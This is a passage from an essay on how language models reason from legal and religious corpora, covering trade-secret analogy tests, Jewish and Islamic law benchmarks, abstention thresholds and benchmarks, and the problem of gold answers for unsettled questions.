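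Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, went further by putting everything a model needed into the prompt. They used invented trade secret disputes, described by factors as in Horty's model. Each problem had a precedent and a new case, with four factors each, and a chart linking the factors to broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep her information secret. The models had to find differences a lawyer could use to argue that the precedent should not control the new case.

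All the models perfectly completed the easiest task, which was to list the differences that weaken the analogy between the precedent and the new case. These are points favouring the precedent's winner that the new case lacks, and points favouring the precedent's loser that appear only in the new case.

The models then had to judge how a lawyer could use a difference between the precedent and the new case. Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent won after taking security measures, and the new plaintiff took none. The defendant can emphasise this difference if nothing else shows that the new plaintiff protected her information. If the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, the plaintiff can downplay the difference, because the agreement serves the same purpose as security measures. The chart that links factors to legal concerns marks some links as weak, and a weak link does not count if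 a factor on the other side has a strong link to the same concern. GPT-5 was right 92.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.8%.

In the hardest task, the models had to find every *significant* difference, one that a lawyer can emphasise and the other side can't downplay. The reasoning models' scores fell to between 11.5% and 34.0%. In one problem, GPT-OSS-120B overlooked a path in the chart from the defendant's use of invasive techniques to a broader issue in the plaintiff's favour. It therefore treated another difference as significant when the other side could have downplayed it.

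Some of this drop comes from strict marking, since one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering got 78.7% on single differences. If it judged four differences independently at that rate, it would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to its actual 34.0%. The same calculation gives about 72% for GPT-5, which scored no higher than Qwen3. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had trouble combining steps it could usually carry out one at a time.

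The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. On single differences, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models overthink hard problems and get stuck in unproductive loops, but the difficulty of a problem could cause both the long reasoning and the mistake. Their comparison of two versions of Qwen3 suggests that reasoning before answering helps. The version that didn't do so scored only 30.0% on single differences and never found a complete set of significant differences.

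A lack of legal knowledge cannot explain these failures, because the prompt included the factors, the chart and the rules. But the task is mechanical, and newer models would probably do better. The task also contains no unsettled cases. A computer program worked out every correct answer from fixed rules. Nobody asked the models whether a significant difference was important enough to change the result, which is what the judge had to decide in case C of the earlier trade secrets example.

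### Looking for factors inside a model

In that study the researchers chose the factors, but a practising lawyer has to find them in a client's account. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for signs that three small open models, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, recognise such factors in about 7,900 short generated passages. Some passages expressed one of 26 trade secret factors, such as a company leaving specifications on a shared drive that anyone could open, and others expressed none.

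As a model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley trained a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to tell from these numbers whether a factor was present. They measured how often the probe ranked a passage with the factor above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The probes scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

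They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each factor, a single well-chosen feature scored at least 0.86. Five features chosen at random scored 0.53 to 0.58 on average.

These results show that the models contain the information, but not that they understand it as a lawyer would. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words was also nearly perfect, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary. In the smallest model, the best feature for "the defendant could have reverse-engineered the product" was also the best one for "the defendant did reverse-engineer it", which a court would treat as a different fact. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing with passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.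 They also propose suppressing a feature to see whether the model's answers change, since a model may contain information that it never uses.

The passages were short and clear, and the checkers almost always agreed about which factors each one contained. In harder cases, where lawyers argue, for example, about whether somebody was deceiving or only bargaining hard, there may be no agreed label for a probe to predict.

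### A priest's blessing

In *AI and Jewish Law*, Michael Broyde, a law professor and rabbi, asked ChatGPT 4.0 whether a *kohen*, a man descended from the ancient priests, may give the priestly blessing in synagogue if he is married to another man. Almost nobody had written about this question. Broyde submitted the article in June 2023, so the model is long out of date. Traditional Jewish law forbids sex between men. In another article, Broyde had concluded that the law still lets such a man give the blessing, although a community could forbid it as an exceptional measure.

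He first had ChatGPT translate the rabbinic texts he had used in that article, none of which discussed the case. ChatGPT's first answer relied on four of them: *Shulchan Aruch HaRav*, *Aruch HaShulchan*, *Piskei Teshuvot* and *Yalkut Yosef*. According to this answer, priests who have sinned may generally still give the blessing, because it comes from God and because nobody should tell a sinner to neglect a commandment as well. The exceptions include a priest who publicly breaks the Sabbath and one who breaks a rule specific to priests, such as by marrying a woman forbidden to them. The answer did not treat a same-sex marriage as changing a man's status in this way, and concluded that he may "technically" give the blessing.

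Broyde had ChatGPT generate another answer, which explained the distinction better. According to that answer, breaking the ban on sex between men is not a specifically priestly offence, because the ban applies to all Jewish men. This is recognisably an argument from a ratio.

ChatGPT's later answers were less steady. In a longer essay, it wrote that many authorities would probably consider the man ineligible. Asked for the strongest case against him, it argued that letting him give the blessing might make the congregation seem to approve of his marriage. It called this problem *marit ayin* (the appearance of wrongdoing), a term that was not in the texts Broyde supplied. Broyde noticed that ChatGPT used the term in its loose everyday sense rather than the Talmud's narrower one, but he was impressed that it had introduced the idea. The same answer cited page 32a of the Talmud's tractate Berakhot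 for the claim that various sins disqualify priests. The relevant passage is on 32b and concerns only a priest who has killed someone.

Broyde thought the first answer did the basic analysis well, the regenerated one was better, and the long essay was worse. He called ChatGPT's handling of the sources disjointed and incomplete. Even the best answer missed that three of the works seemed to permit the blessing unless the priest was in a relationship forbidden specifically to priests.

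The texts made a large difference. When Broyde's colleague Paul Wolpe asked ChatGPT the same question without them, Broyde found the answer almost worthless as Jewish law. It cited no legal sources and mostly contrasted traditional and progressive opinion. This suggests that ChatGPT could reason better from rulings it was given than from what it had learned in training. But Broyde had already selected those rulings, which is much of the work in a new case. Another friend, Steven Weiner, told him that this made the task more like reading comprehension, and that ChatGPT's arguments might have been much weaker if it had had to search the whole literature.

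Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing extrapolation to an unsettled case, but it is also the least controlled. It had one main question, and the only judge, Broyde, had already reached his own conclusion. He called a different chatbot's "no" plainly wrong, citing his own article. He may be right, but so little has been written on the question that another rabbi might have graded the same answers differently. One of the article's reviewers also pointed out that some relevant discussion was already online.

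### A pen in a falling lift

Broyde's question was new, but rabbis had settled cases close to it. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, Michael Avraham, an Israeli rabbi who writes about philosophy, considered whether a machine could go beyond such close precedents. He expected the chatbots of 2023 to find precedents and apply principles fairly easily, but to have much more trouble with creative analogies. He thought machines would eventually overcome this. In his view, modern rabbis have no formal power to bind anyone and people rely on them because they are experts, so people could also rely on a machine that proved equally expert in tests judged by rabbis.

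In a later column, *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, Avraham considered situations far outside a rabbi's experience. In one, two people are in a lift whose cable has snapped. One wants to write a last note to his family, but the other refuses to lend him a pen. The ordinary law of theft would forbid him to take it by force, but Avraham suggests that property rights may mean nothing in the last thirty seconds of two people's lives. He reports that a rabbi in the Kovno Ghetto made a similar argument about property there during the Holocaust. He thinks a later scholar who criticised this ruling was in no position to judge it.

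A case can also look easier from a distance than it did to the people in it. Another Kovno rabbi, Ephraim Oshry, considered whether a man could cook on the Sabbath to escape forced labour that might kill him, and permitted it after working carefully through the sources. Avraham found the answer obvious, because saving life overrides the Sabbath. He suggests that after years in the ghetto, Oshry no longer saw such danger as exceptional.

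Avraham does not think a machine needs to have been in a ghetto or a falling lift to rule on questions that arise there. He argues that a rabbi needs to understand the questioner's situation but does not need to share the feeling. A developer could train a machine on many people's descriptions of their circumstances, perhaps with video, and the rulings they received. When asked elsewhere about situations that had never existed before, Avraham answered that the machine imitates the judgment a human would have made.

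Imitation needs examples, and these cases have the fewest. A machine could match every ruling about ordinary theft and still treat the pen as ordinary property. It is also unclear whom the machine should imitate, since the rabbi in the ghetto and his later critic disagreed. Human rabbis have the same problem, however, and a model trained on survivors' testimony might have more information about the ghetto than a rabbi who had read little of it. Avraham seems less confident in another exchange. A reader proposed that an AI could refer unique cases to a rabbi and learn from his rulings until few such cases remained. Avraham replied that people would still need to study, because there is no substitute for human judgment.

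Another reader tried something similar on a small scale. He gave the chatbot Grok a collection of Rabbi Asher Weiss's answers and asked it to predict Weiss's reply to a new question, about bringing dogs to a Hasidic school for the pupils' benefit. Grok predicted a detailed ruling, possibly with conditions, that would address Hasidic misgivings about dogs. Weiss's actual reply considered only the children's needs and compared the dogs to Abraham's donkey. Avraham thought this showed only that the imitation was not yet good enough. A single failed prediction proves little, but researchers could collect many predictions before the rabbis reply, so that no model could have seen the answers.

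## When should a model answer, defer or abstain?

A model that predicts a rabbi's rulings badly can still be useful if it passes him the right questions. It should hold back from ruling in three situations, each of which calls for a different reply: when the corpus settles the question but the model doesn't know the answer, when the model lacks a fact about the case, and when the corpus doesn't settle the question.

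### Bananas, soup and papaya

Jews say a blessing before they eat, and the wording depends on the food. The settled blessing for a banana is the one for things that grow from the ground, because Jewish law does not count the banana plant as a tree. A model that is unsure of this should look it up, and if it can't, it should abstain and say that it doesn't know.

Someone who asks which blessing to say over soup has left out a necessary fact, since barley soup and carrot soup take different blessings. The model should ask what is in the soup.

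Papaya is harder, because rabbis disagree about whether the plant counts as a tree. A longer search or a better description of the fruit won't settle the disagreement. The model should explain the competing views, say who holds them, and defer to the questioner's own rabbi.

Mixing up these replies does harm. A search about papaya may return only one rabbi's ruling, and a model that reports it as the law makes a disputed question look settled. A model that replies "authorities differ, ask your rabbi" about the banana wastes the user's time and the rabbi's.

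*AI for Halacha* (Mann, 2026) similarly distinguishes information about established law from a ruling on a new or disputed question. Mann, a rabbi who answers questions from the public, asked three AI models about the blessings for seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one correct answer, but their answers differed on the foods that authorities dispute. Seven foods is a small sample, though, and in the study of 500 appeals that had divided the judges, the models mostly agreed with each other.

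### The threshold for answering

Suppose that a question has a correct answer and that the model will give it with probability $p$. Count a correct answer as worth 1 point. An error costs $k$ points, and a deferral costs $d$ points in delay and trouble. The average value of answering is

$$p - k(1-p) = (1+k)p - k.$$

Deferring is worth $-d$. Answering is therefore better when $(1+k)p - k > -d$, or

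$$p > \frac{k-d}{1+k}.$$

If $k=4$ and $d=0.2$, the threshold is $3.8/5 = 0.76$, so a model should answer if it has an 80% chance of being right but not if it has a 70% chance.

The threshold for answering depends on the penalties for errors and deferrals. If the penalty for an error is 19 points instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.94. If the penalty for an error is 4 but the user urgently needs a reply, so that the penalty for deferring is 2, the threshold falls to 0.4. When the penalty for deferring is larger than the penalty for an error, the threshold is below zero and the model should always answer. The Mishnah's rule about the collapsed building follows the same logic.

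Searching first is often better than answering immediately or deferring. Under the original scoring, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.5 points on average by answering and 0.2 by deferring. If searching takes off 0.1 points but raises the model's chance of being right to 95%, searching and then answering gains 0.65 points on average.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing a rule of this kind, along with its scoring, into test instructions. The model is to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. An error loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. This is the same formula with $d=0$. A test that gives zero for both errors and abstentions has $k=d=0$, so its threshold is zero and a model can only gain by guessing.

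Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that any single score gives abstention a value, even if nobody chose that value. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error, while the hallucination rate treats it like a correct answer. The paper instead reports *coverage*, the share of questions a model answers, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. If one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, we can't tell which is better at abstaining until we compare them at the same coverage.

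Somebody also has to choose the threshold. In the method that Zhang and colleagues recommend, a separate program estimates how likely each answer is to be right and withholds the doubtful ones, so an operator can change the threshold without retraining the model. On three tests of factual knowledge, the method's average risk was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than that of three methods that train the model itself to abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training models to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, which would let users choose the threshold. An earlier attempt at this failed to make models behave differently at different targets. Either approach would suit a religious community better than a fixed threshold, because how serious an error is depends on the community's own law.

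### When no answer is correct

The formula breaks down for papaya because $p$ is the chance of giving the correct answer, and both views may be legitimate. If we count both as correct, $p$ is 1 whichever the model picks, so under the formula it should announce one of them. If we count neither as correct, $p$ is 0 and the model should defer. Deferring is better, but the formula gives the same score to a bare "I don't know" and to a careful explanation of the dispute, which are very different replies for the person asking.

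On Dworkin's view, one of the rabbis is right, so $p$ is still meaningful. But nobody could check how accurate the model's estimate of $p$ was, because that requires a set of similar questions with agreed answers.

A model can still produce a confident answer. If nine-tenths of its training text follows one rabbi, it may give his ruling a probability of 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.76. That probability would reflect how often people had repeated his view, but an operator who relied on the threshold would accept the answer.

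### Rulings that a model doesn't know

Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, tested models on questions that do have settled answers. Their benchmark, FiqhQA, contains 120 questions about worship, marriage and divorce in Islamic law. Each comes in Arabic and English, with one answer for each of the four Sunni schools. For example, Hanafis and Malikis reject funeral prayers for someone whose body is absent, while Shafi'is and Hanbalis accept them. The prompt names a school, so the question has a settled answer even when the schools disagree.

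The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the best three of six models, all now old. Fanar is a model built for Arabic and English.

| Model | Maliki (English) | Hanafi (English) | Shafi'i (English) | Hanbali (English) | All schools (English) | All schools (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 41 | 26 |
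| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |

Every model did worse in Arabic, even though the source was an Arabic encyclopedia and the English questions were translations. Atif and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law because the web has more Hanafi material. Their figures show a similar gap for Gemini, although they write that it has none. The answer key might also explain the gap. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so the Hanafi answers may be more accurate. GPT-4o's overall lead is slightly suspect because GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, translated them and graded the results, although people checked its drafts and a sample of its grades.

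The researchers then gave the models 48 of the questions in each language and told them to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. GPT-4o never abstained in English, and got about 45% of its answers wrong. Gemini abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions, answered 9% correctly and got 1% wrong. Atif and colleagues call Gemini's strategy conservative and reliable.

Gemini's Arabic replies were conservative but hardly useful. With $k=4$ and $d=0.2$, they score an average of $0.09 - 0.04 - 0.18 = -0.13$, barely better than the $-0.2$ that a program would score by deferring every question. GPT-4o's English replies score about $-1.24$, which is far worse than deferring everything.

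Threats are evidently a poor way to set a model's threshold for abstaining. When a stricter prompt added that the user would go to prison if the model made a mistake, GPT-4o abstained on 38% of the Arabic questions but still got 30% wrong. Fanar abstained on only 4% of the English questions, down from 25% under the milder prompt.

### Does reasoning make models less willing to abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

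The benchmark sorts the questions into six overlapping groups. When the context or the user's intention is unclear, the model should ask. When its information may be out of date, it should search. When nobody knows the answer, it should explain what is unknown, and when the answer depends on personal opinion, it should explain what people disagree about. When the question rests on a false premise, it should correct the premise. However, the benchmark counts any reply that avoids a definite answer as an abstention, so a model can score well by hedging about the dog when it should have asked how much she weighs.

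Models did well on questions with unknown answers but often failed when the context was incomplete. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. To study the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average and often invented the missing fact. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

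Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training are responsible. Developers usually train reasoning on problems with checkable answers and reward the model for getting them right, so the model gains nothing by saying that a problem can't be solved. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, though the researchers doubt that it fixed the underlying weakness.

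Later studies of small and medium-sized open models mostly agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters abstained less reliably than people. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept trying to solve the problem. Training that rewarded them for stopping at that point raised abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) reports that reasoning made the larger models it tested worse at abstaining on questions about their surroundings. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain and then state what was missing, which did as well as much larger models without such training.

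### Missing facts that don't matter

A missing fact is a reason to abstain only if it could change the answer. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a missing fact could change the answer, with scoring systems that doctors use to make decisions. One of these, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

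Suppose a patient's notes don't mention diabetes. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has two points, so she is at high risk either way. A 60-year-old with none of the other risk factors can have at most one, so he isn't. But a 60-year-old whose only known risk factor is high blood pressure could have one point or two, and the doctor needs to find out. In general, if $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest totals the patient could have and $T$ is the threshold, the question is determinate when

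$$S_{\min} \ge T \quad\text{or}\quad S_{\max} < T.$$

Watanabe and colleagues tested each of eight models only on scoring systems it had already explained correctly, so its mistakes could not be due to ignorance of the rules. The models were nearly perfect when the notes were complete. The table shows how six of them did with incomplete notes. The cautious prompt told the model to reason step by step and answer only if it was extremely confident.

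| Percentage correct | Facts sufficient, plain prompt | Facts sufficient, cautious prompt | Facts insufficient, plain prompt | Facts insufficient, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 97 | 34 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 69 |

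Mistakes in the first two columns are mostly needless abstentions, and those in the last two are premature judgments, which were more common. In 102 of the 125 mistakes the researchers examined, the model had filled in a missing fact, often by assuming that a condition the notes didn't mention was absent.

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that models trade one error for the other by changing how often they abstain overall instead of working out which cases are determinate. Llama 4 Maverick fits this description well. But for six of the eight models, including the first four in the table, the cautious prompt reduced premature judgments without increasing mistakes when the facts were sufficient. The trade-off therefore doesn't look inevitable, though the benchmark has only 94 cases, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

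Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning also improved all eight models' results when the facts were insufficient. GPT-5.2 went from 11% to 57%, and the others improved by 3 to 11 points. AbstentionBench's results on reasoning training are therefore a poor reason to stop models from reasoning before they answer.

A model can apply the same test to disputed rules by working out the ruling under each reading and checking whether the results differ. If someone wants to turn on the electric fan on the Sabbath just for comfort, Karelitz's and Auerbach's readings lead to the same advice, so the model can give it and mention the dispute. If he has a pressing need for it, the two readings can lead to different advice, so the model should ask about his situation and defer. A confidence threshold can't distinguish between these two cases.

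### The case against a single answer

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that models too often choose one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. A fluent answer then hides the alternatives from people who might have preferred them. After state law banned library books that depicted "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find them. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no from the model conceals this and makes a value judgment look like a fact.

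Judges and officials also have to choose between meanings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answer usually lacks the safeguards of an official decision, such as the chance to appeal. A single system also answers an enormous number of people, who often treat its answers as final.

Most critics of Judge Newsom's experiment doubted that a chatbot could reliably find the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the assumption that the word has a single ordinary meaning. If they are right, a more accurate model would not solve the problem, and agreement between models could make it worse by suggesting that nobody had ever disagreed about what the word means.

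Their paper is a philosophical argument with examples, so it doesn't show how often users are misled. They also accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. One remedy they describe is to apply several paraphrases of a policy to the same case, and send the case to the people who wrote the policy if the verdicts differ. This would catch some unsettled cases, but it would also send along some clear ones, because rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the rule is not in doubt.

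Rabbi Aryeh Klapper suggested another remedy on a panel recorded by 18Forty, a Jewish media organisation. He said that most questions in Jewish law have several legitimate answers, so following a chatbot that picks among them is like rolling dice, and the resulting decisions may not fit together into a coherent religious life. For each possible ruling, he would have the chatbot show nine other questions that the same approach would decide, then ask the user which pattern fits their idea of religious life. This would make the alternatives much clearer, but it is a lot to read for someone who needs a quick answer.

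### What refusing costs

Gil Student, a rabbi on the same panel, gave the example of a hiker in a forest at sunset who wants to know whether he can still say the afternoon prayer. If the chatbot tells him to ask a rabbi, the time for the prayer may pass before he gets a reply. Watanabe and colleagues note that needless abstention in medicine can delay treatment or lead to unnecessary tests.

Some people have no rabbi or are too embarrassed to ask one. If a carefully designed chatbot turns them away, they will probably ask a less careful one. In an interview that Rabbinical Alliance (2026) posted, Student said, "It is not right to abandon people to ChatGPT." Forbidding everything is not a safe alternative. Raskin, in *AI Paskening Halacha*, opposes letting AI rule on Jewish law, but he also points out that forbidding things unnecessarily is wrong and can lead to wrongful leniency elsewhere.

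Deferral also makes work for the people who receive the deferred questions. Klapper mentioned that popular rabbis already receive large numbers of repetitive questions. If a chatbot handles a million questions a day and defers 1% of them, it sends 10,000 people a day to human authorities. Each extra deferral lengthens the wait for everyone else, so the cost $d$ in the formula rises with the number of deferrals. A big retailer whose agents escalated as often as those in the DRIP-R experiment would need a large staff to handle the escalations.

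A model that defers a question can limit the harm from the delay by telling the user what to do in the meantime. Religious traditions have default rules for cases of doubt, and the model can include the relevant one in its reply.

### Sending practical questions to a rabbi

The Orthodox Union, an American Jewish organisation where Student works, has built OHRBIT, an app that recommends lectures and articles. It had launched by 6 March 2026, according to Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *OHRBIT* (2026). The app also has a chatbot that draws on about 150,000 lectures and several thousand books. In Jewish Action's *Spotify for Shiurim?*, Student said the chatbot should help people learn rather than give definitive answers about Jewish law. It tells users when it has no source and why they should take practical questions to their rabbi.

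Student originally wanted the chatbot only to quote lectures and link to them. He told the 18Forty panel that feedback showed nobody wanted this and people wanted an answer. As a compromise, the finished chatbot gives answers but also advises users to ask a rabbi and warns that AI makes mistakes.

This arrangement is sensible for someone who is studying, but the hiker will probably act on the answer and ignore the advice to ask a rabbi. There seem to be no published figures on how many users follow that advice. If the chatbot gives the same advice about bananas as about papaya, users may also learn to skip it, and then it won't help them notice which questions need a rabbi.

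One argument for sending people to a rabbi is that a ruling depends on who is asking. Raskin writes that a rabbi must know the sources, the details of the question, and how to apply the law to the person's circumstances and level of observance. For this reason, rabbis have sometimes given opposite rulings on the same question, and have been reluctant to answer certain questions by phone or text from people they didn't know.

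Student described a newly religious man who asked his rabbi a question about his prayer shawl. Almost nobody else from his background wore one in that study hall, and the rabbi told him to stop wearing it because standing out would make his new life harder. A chatbot could have answered the question correctly without learning about his situation. But knowing his situation doesn't settle what the rabbi should do. Klapper replied that a rabbi might instead persuade the others to accept the shawl, particularly if the man was deeply attached to his family's custom.

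This is partly a problem of missing facts, which a model can ask for. Klapper expects AI to take most medical histories before long because it has endless patience, and thinks it could soon match an average rabbi on most questions. Atif and colleagues argue that on complex financial questions a model should ask for the missing details instead of just abstaining. But a model can only ask about facts it identifies as possibly relevant, while a rabbi who has known someone for years may already have noticed what matters.

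Klapper's other objection is about responsibility, and more information would not answer it. He asked who brings the sin offering, the sacrifice that biblical law requires for some unintentional sins, if a ruling is wrong. A rabbi can take on part of the responsibility for a decision, but a machine can't, so all of it stays with the user. Raskin adds that the Torah gives living rabbis the power to decide. On either view, people should take some questions to a rabbi even if a model would give the same answer. Avraham, who thinks people rely on modern rabbis for their expertise, has less reason to insist on this.

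Zach Fish, who develops AI tools for Jewish texts and also spoke on the panel, suggested using a chatbot to prepare for a conversation with a rabbi. It can explain the background and find the main sources, so that someone who would have been embarrassed to ask can ask an informed question. Klapper said the best questions he receives come from people who have already read several articles and a published ruling, have reached a tentative answer, and want to discuss whether it is right.

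## How can fidelity to a corpus be measured without an answer key?

A single gold answer works well for a settled question, such as which blessing to say over a banana. When the question is unsettled, whoever writes the answer key has to pick one of several defensible answers, and a model that picks another loses marks.

### An answer key for an unclear policy

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found this problem in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and changes bookings or orders under a written policy. A program then compares the result with the gold answer.

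Before looking at any results, Cao checked whether each clause of the policies covered the situation, dealt with borderline cases, fitted with other clauses, and relied on anything unstated. Cao found 17 gaps this way, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail one. Cao then read the records of failed runs to see whether the agent had relied on an unclear clause, and whether a competent human could have made the same choice. From these records, Cao confirmed that five of the airline gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks.

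One of these clauses lets an agent offer a certificate to a customer with a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 usually interpreted this to mean that a customer who keeps her booking gets no certificate, but the answer key for two tasks included a certificate for such a customer. In one run, GPT-5 changed a customer's flights and then issued a certificate for the correct amount, $150. The run scored zero because the answer key didn't include a flight change.

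Cao ran three models from 2025 four times on each task:

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven affected airline tasks | 32.1% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| Other 43 airline tasks | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% |

GPT-5 did best on the other tasks and worst on the affected ones, which would be surprising if the affected tasks were merely harder. The models' results also varied more from run to run on the affected tasks.

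These averages probably exaggerate the effect, so the individual examples are better evidence. Cao confirmed a task as affected only if at least one run had failed on it, and this selection alone lowers the affected group's success rate. Seven of Kimi's eight runs on the two certificate tasks ended because of tool errors or missing data, not because of the clause.

The two gaps in the retail policy did no harm, because the shop's software rejects any second change to an order. The airline's software does not check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, so the outcome depends on how the agent reads the policy.

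The company Sierra released a revised test, τ³-bench, which changed 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified, but left the policy as it was. Customers with basic economy tickets can't change their flights but can upgrade their cabin, and one remaining gap is that the policy doesn't say whether they may upgrade first and then change flights. The revised test treats upgrading first as correct in one task and wrong in another, and Cao calls these opposite answers under the same clause. That is slightly unfair, because one customer now asks for the upgrade and the other refuses it, so an agent that thinks the policy allows this route could pass both tasks. But the clause is still unclear, and anyone who writes a new task about it will have to guess what Sierra intended.

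Some answer keys are wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in an earlier version of the test. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which removes those tasks, some of the faulty keys included cancellations that the policy forbade. A task with a wrong key needs a new answer, whereas a task with an unclear clause needs a clearer policy or several acceptable answers.

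### Court decisions as gold answers

Researchers who test models on court cases often treat the court's decision as the correct answer. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, point out that the recorded outcome can depend on whether the parties settled or appealed. If they settle, nobody knows what the court would have decided. They call this *label indeterminacy*. It differs from indeterminacy in the law, because the law may fix an answer even if no court had the chance to give it.

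Steging and Zbiegień tested its effects on fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 makes the final ruling in a few. The researchers treated only the Grand Chamber's rulings as certain. They then trained a text classifier using nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, such as keeping the Chamber's ruling, leaving the case out, or copying the ruling in the most similar Grand Chamber case.

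On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, classifiers trained with the Chamber's rulings scored 14 on later Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Those trained only on Grand Chamber rulings scored 0 on the Chamber cases and 19 on the Grand Chamber cases. All the scores are poor, and with only 34 Grand Chamber cases in the test, the ranking could easily change. But a researcher who treats every recorded decision as correct may still be training and testing a model on the wrong target.

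Six other measures do not rely on a single gold answer. Each detects a different fault, and a model can score well on any one of them without being faithful to the corpus.

### Answers that experts could defend

A researcher can ask experts to list the defensible answers and count the model as right if it gives any of them. This catches rulings that no competent person would make, such as a ruling that pressing a switch counts as ploughing.

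The experts need to mark every reasonable answer, not only their favourite. Suppose experts and a model all think a remark could fairly be called either rude or harmless. If each must choose one label, and the experts pick "harmless" while the model picks "rude", they will appear to disagree completely. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, using five commercial models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The judge that best matched people's forced choices performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

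A long list of acceptable answers makes the test too easy. In the study of Amazon's returns policy, annotators accepted an average of 4.1 outcomes per task, so a program that picked one of the seven possible outcomes at random would pass nearly 60% of the time. Researchers should report how far a model's pass rate exceeds that figure.

A model can also reach an acceptable answer by applying the wrong rule. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) asked two models for the income limits of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes, whose limits vary by state. Of the wrong answers that a model gave consistently, more than half matched two or more documented sources, so the answer alone could not show which source the model had used. Likewise, when several rules give the same right answer, the answer alone cannot show which rule the model applied.

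### The spread of expert opinion

A list of defensible answers gives equal weight to a view that nine experts hold and a view that one holds. To preserve the difference, a researcher can compare how often the experts and the model give each answer. If a share $p_i$ of the experts and a share $q_i$ of the model's replies give answer $i$, the *total variation distance* between them is

$$d=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

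It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two have no answer in common. Suppose that experts are split 60/30/10 among three readings of a rule, and that a model asked 100 times answers 95/5/0. The distance is

$$d=\frac{1}{2}(0.35+0.25+0.10)=0.35,$$

which means that 35 of the model's 100 answers would have to change to match the experts. A test that used the majority view as its gold answer would give this model 95%, even though a user who asked it would hardly ever learn that four in ten experts disagree.

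The distance doesn't measure whether the model and the experts favor the same answer. A model that answered 30/60/10 would reverse the experts' order of preference, but its distance would be only 0.30.

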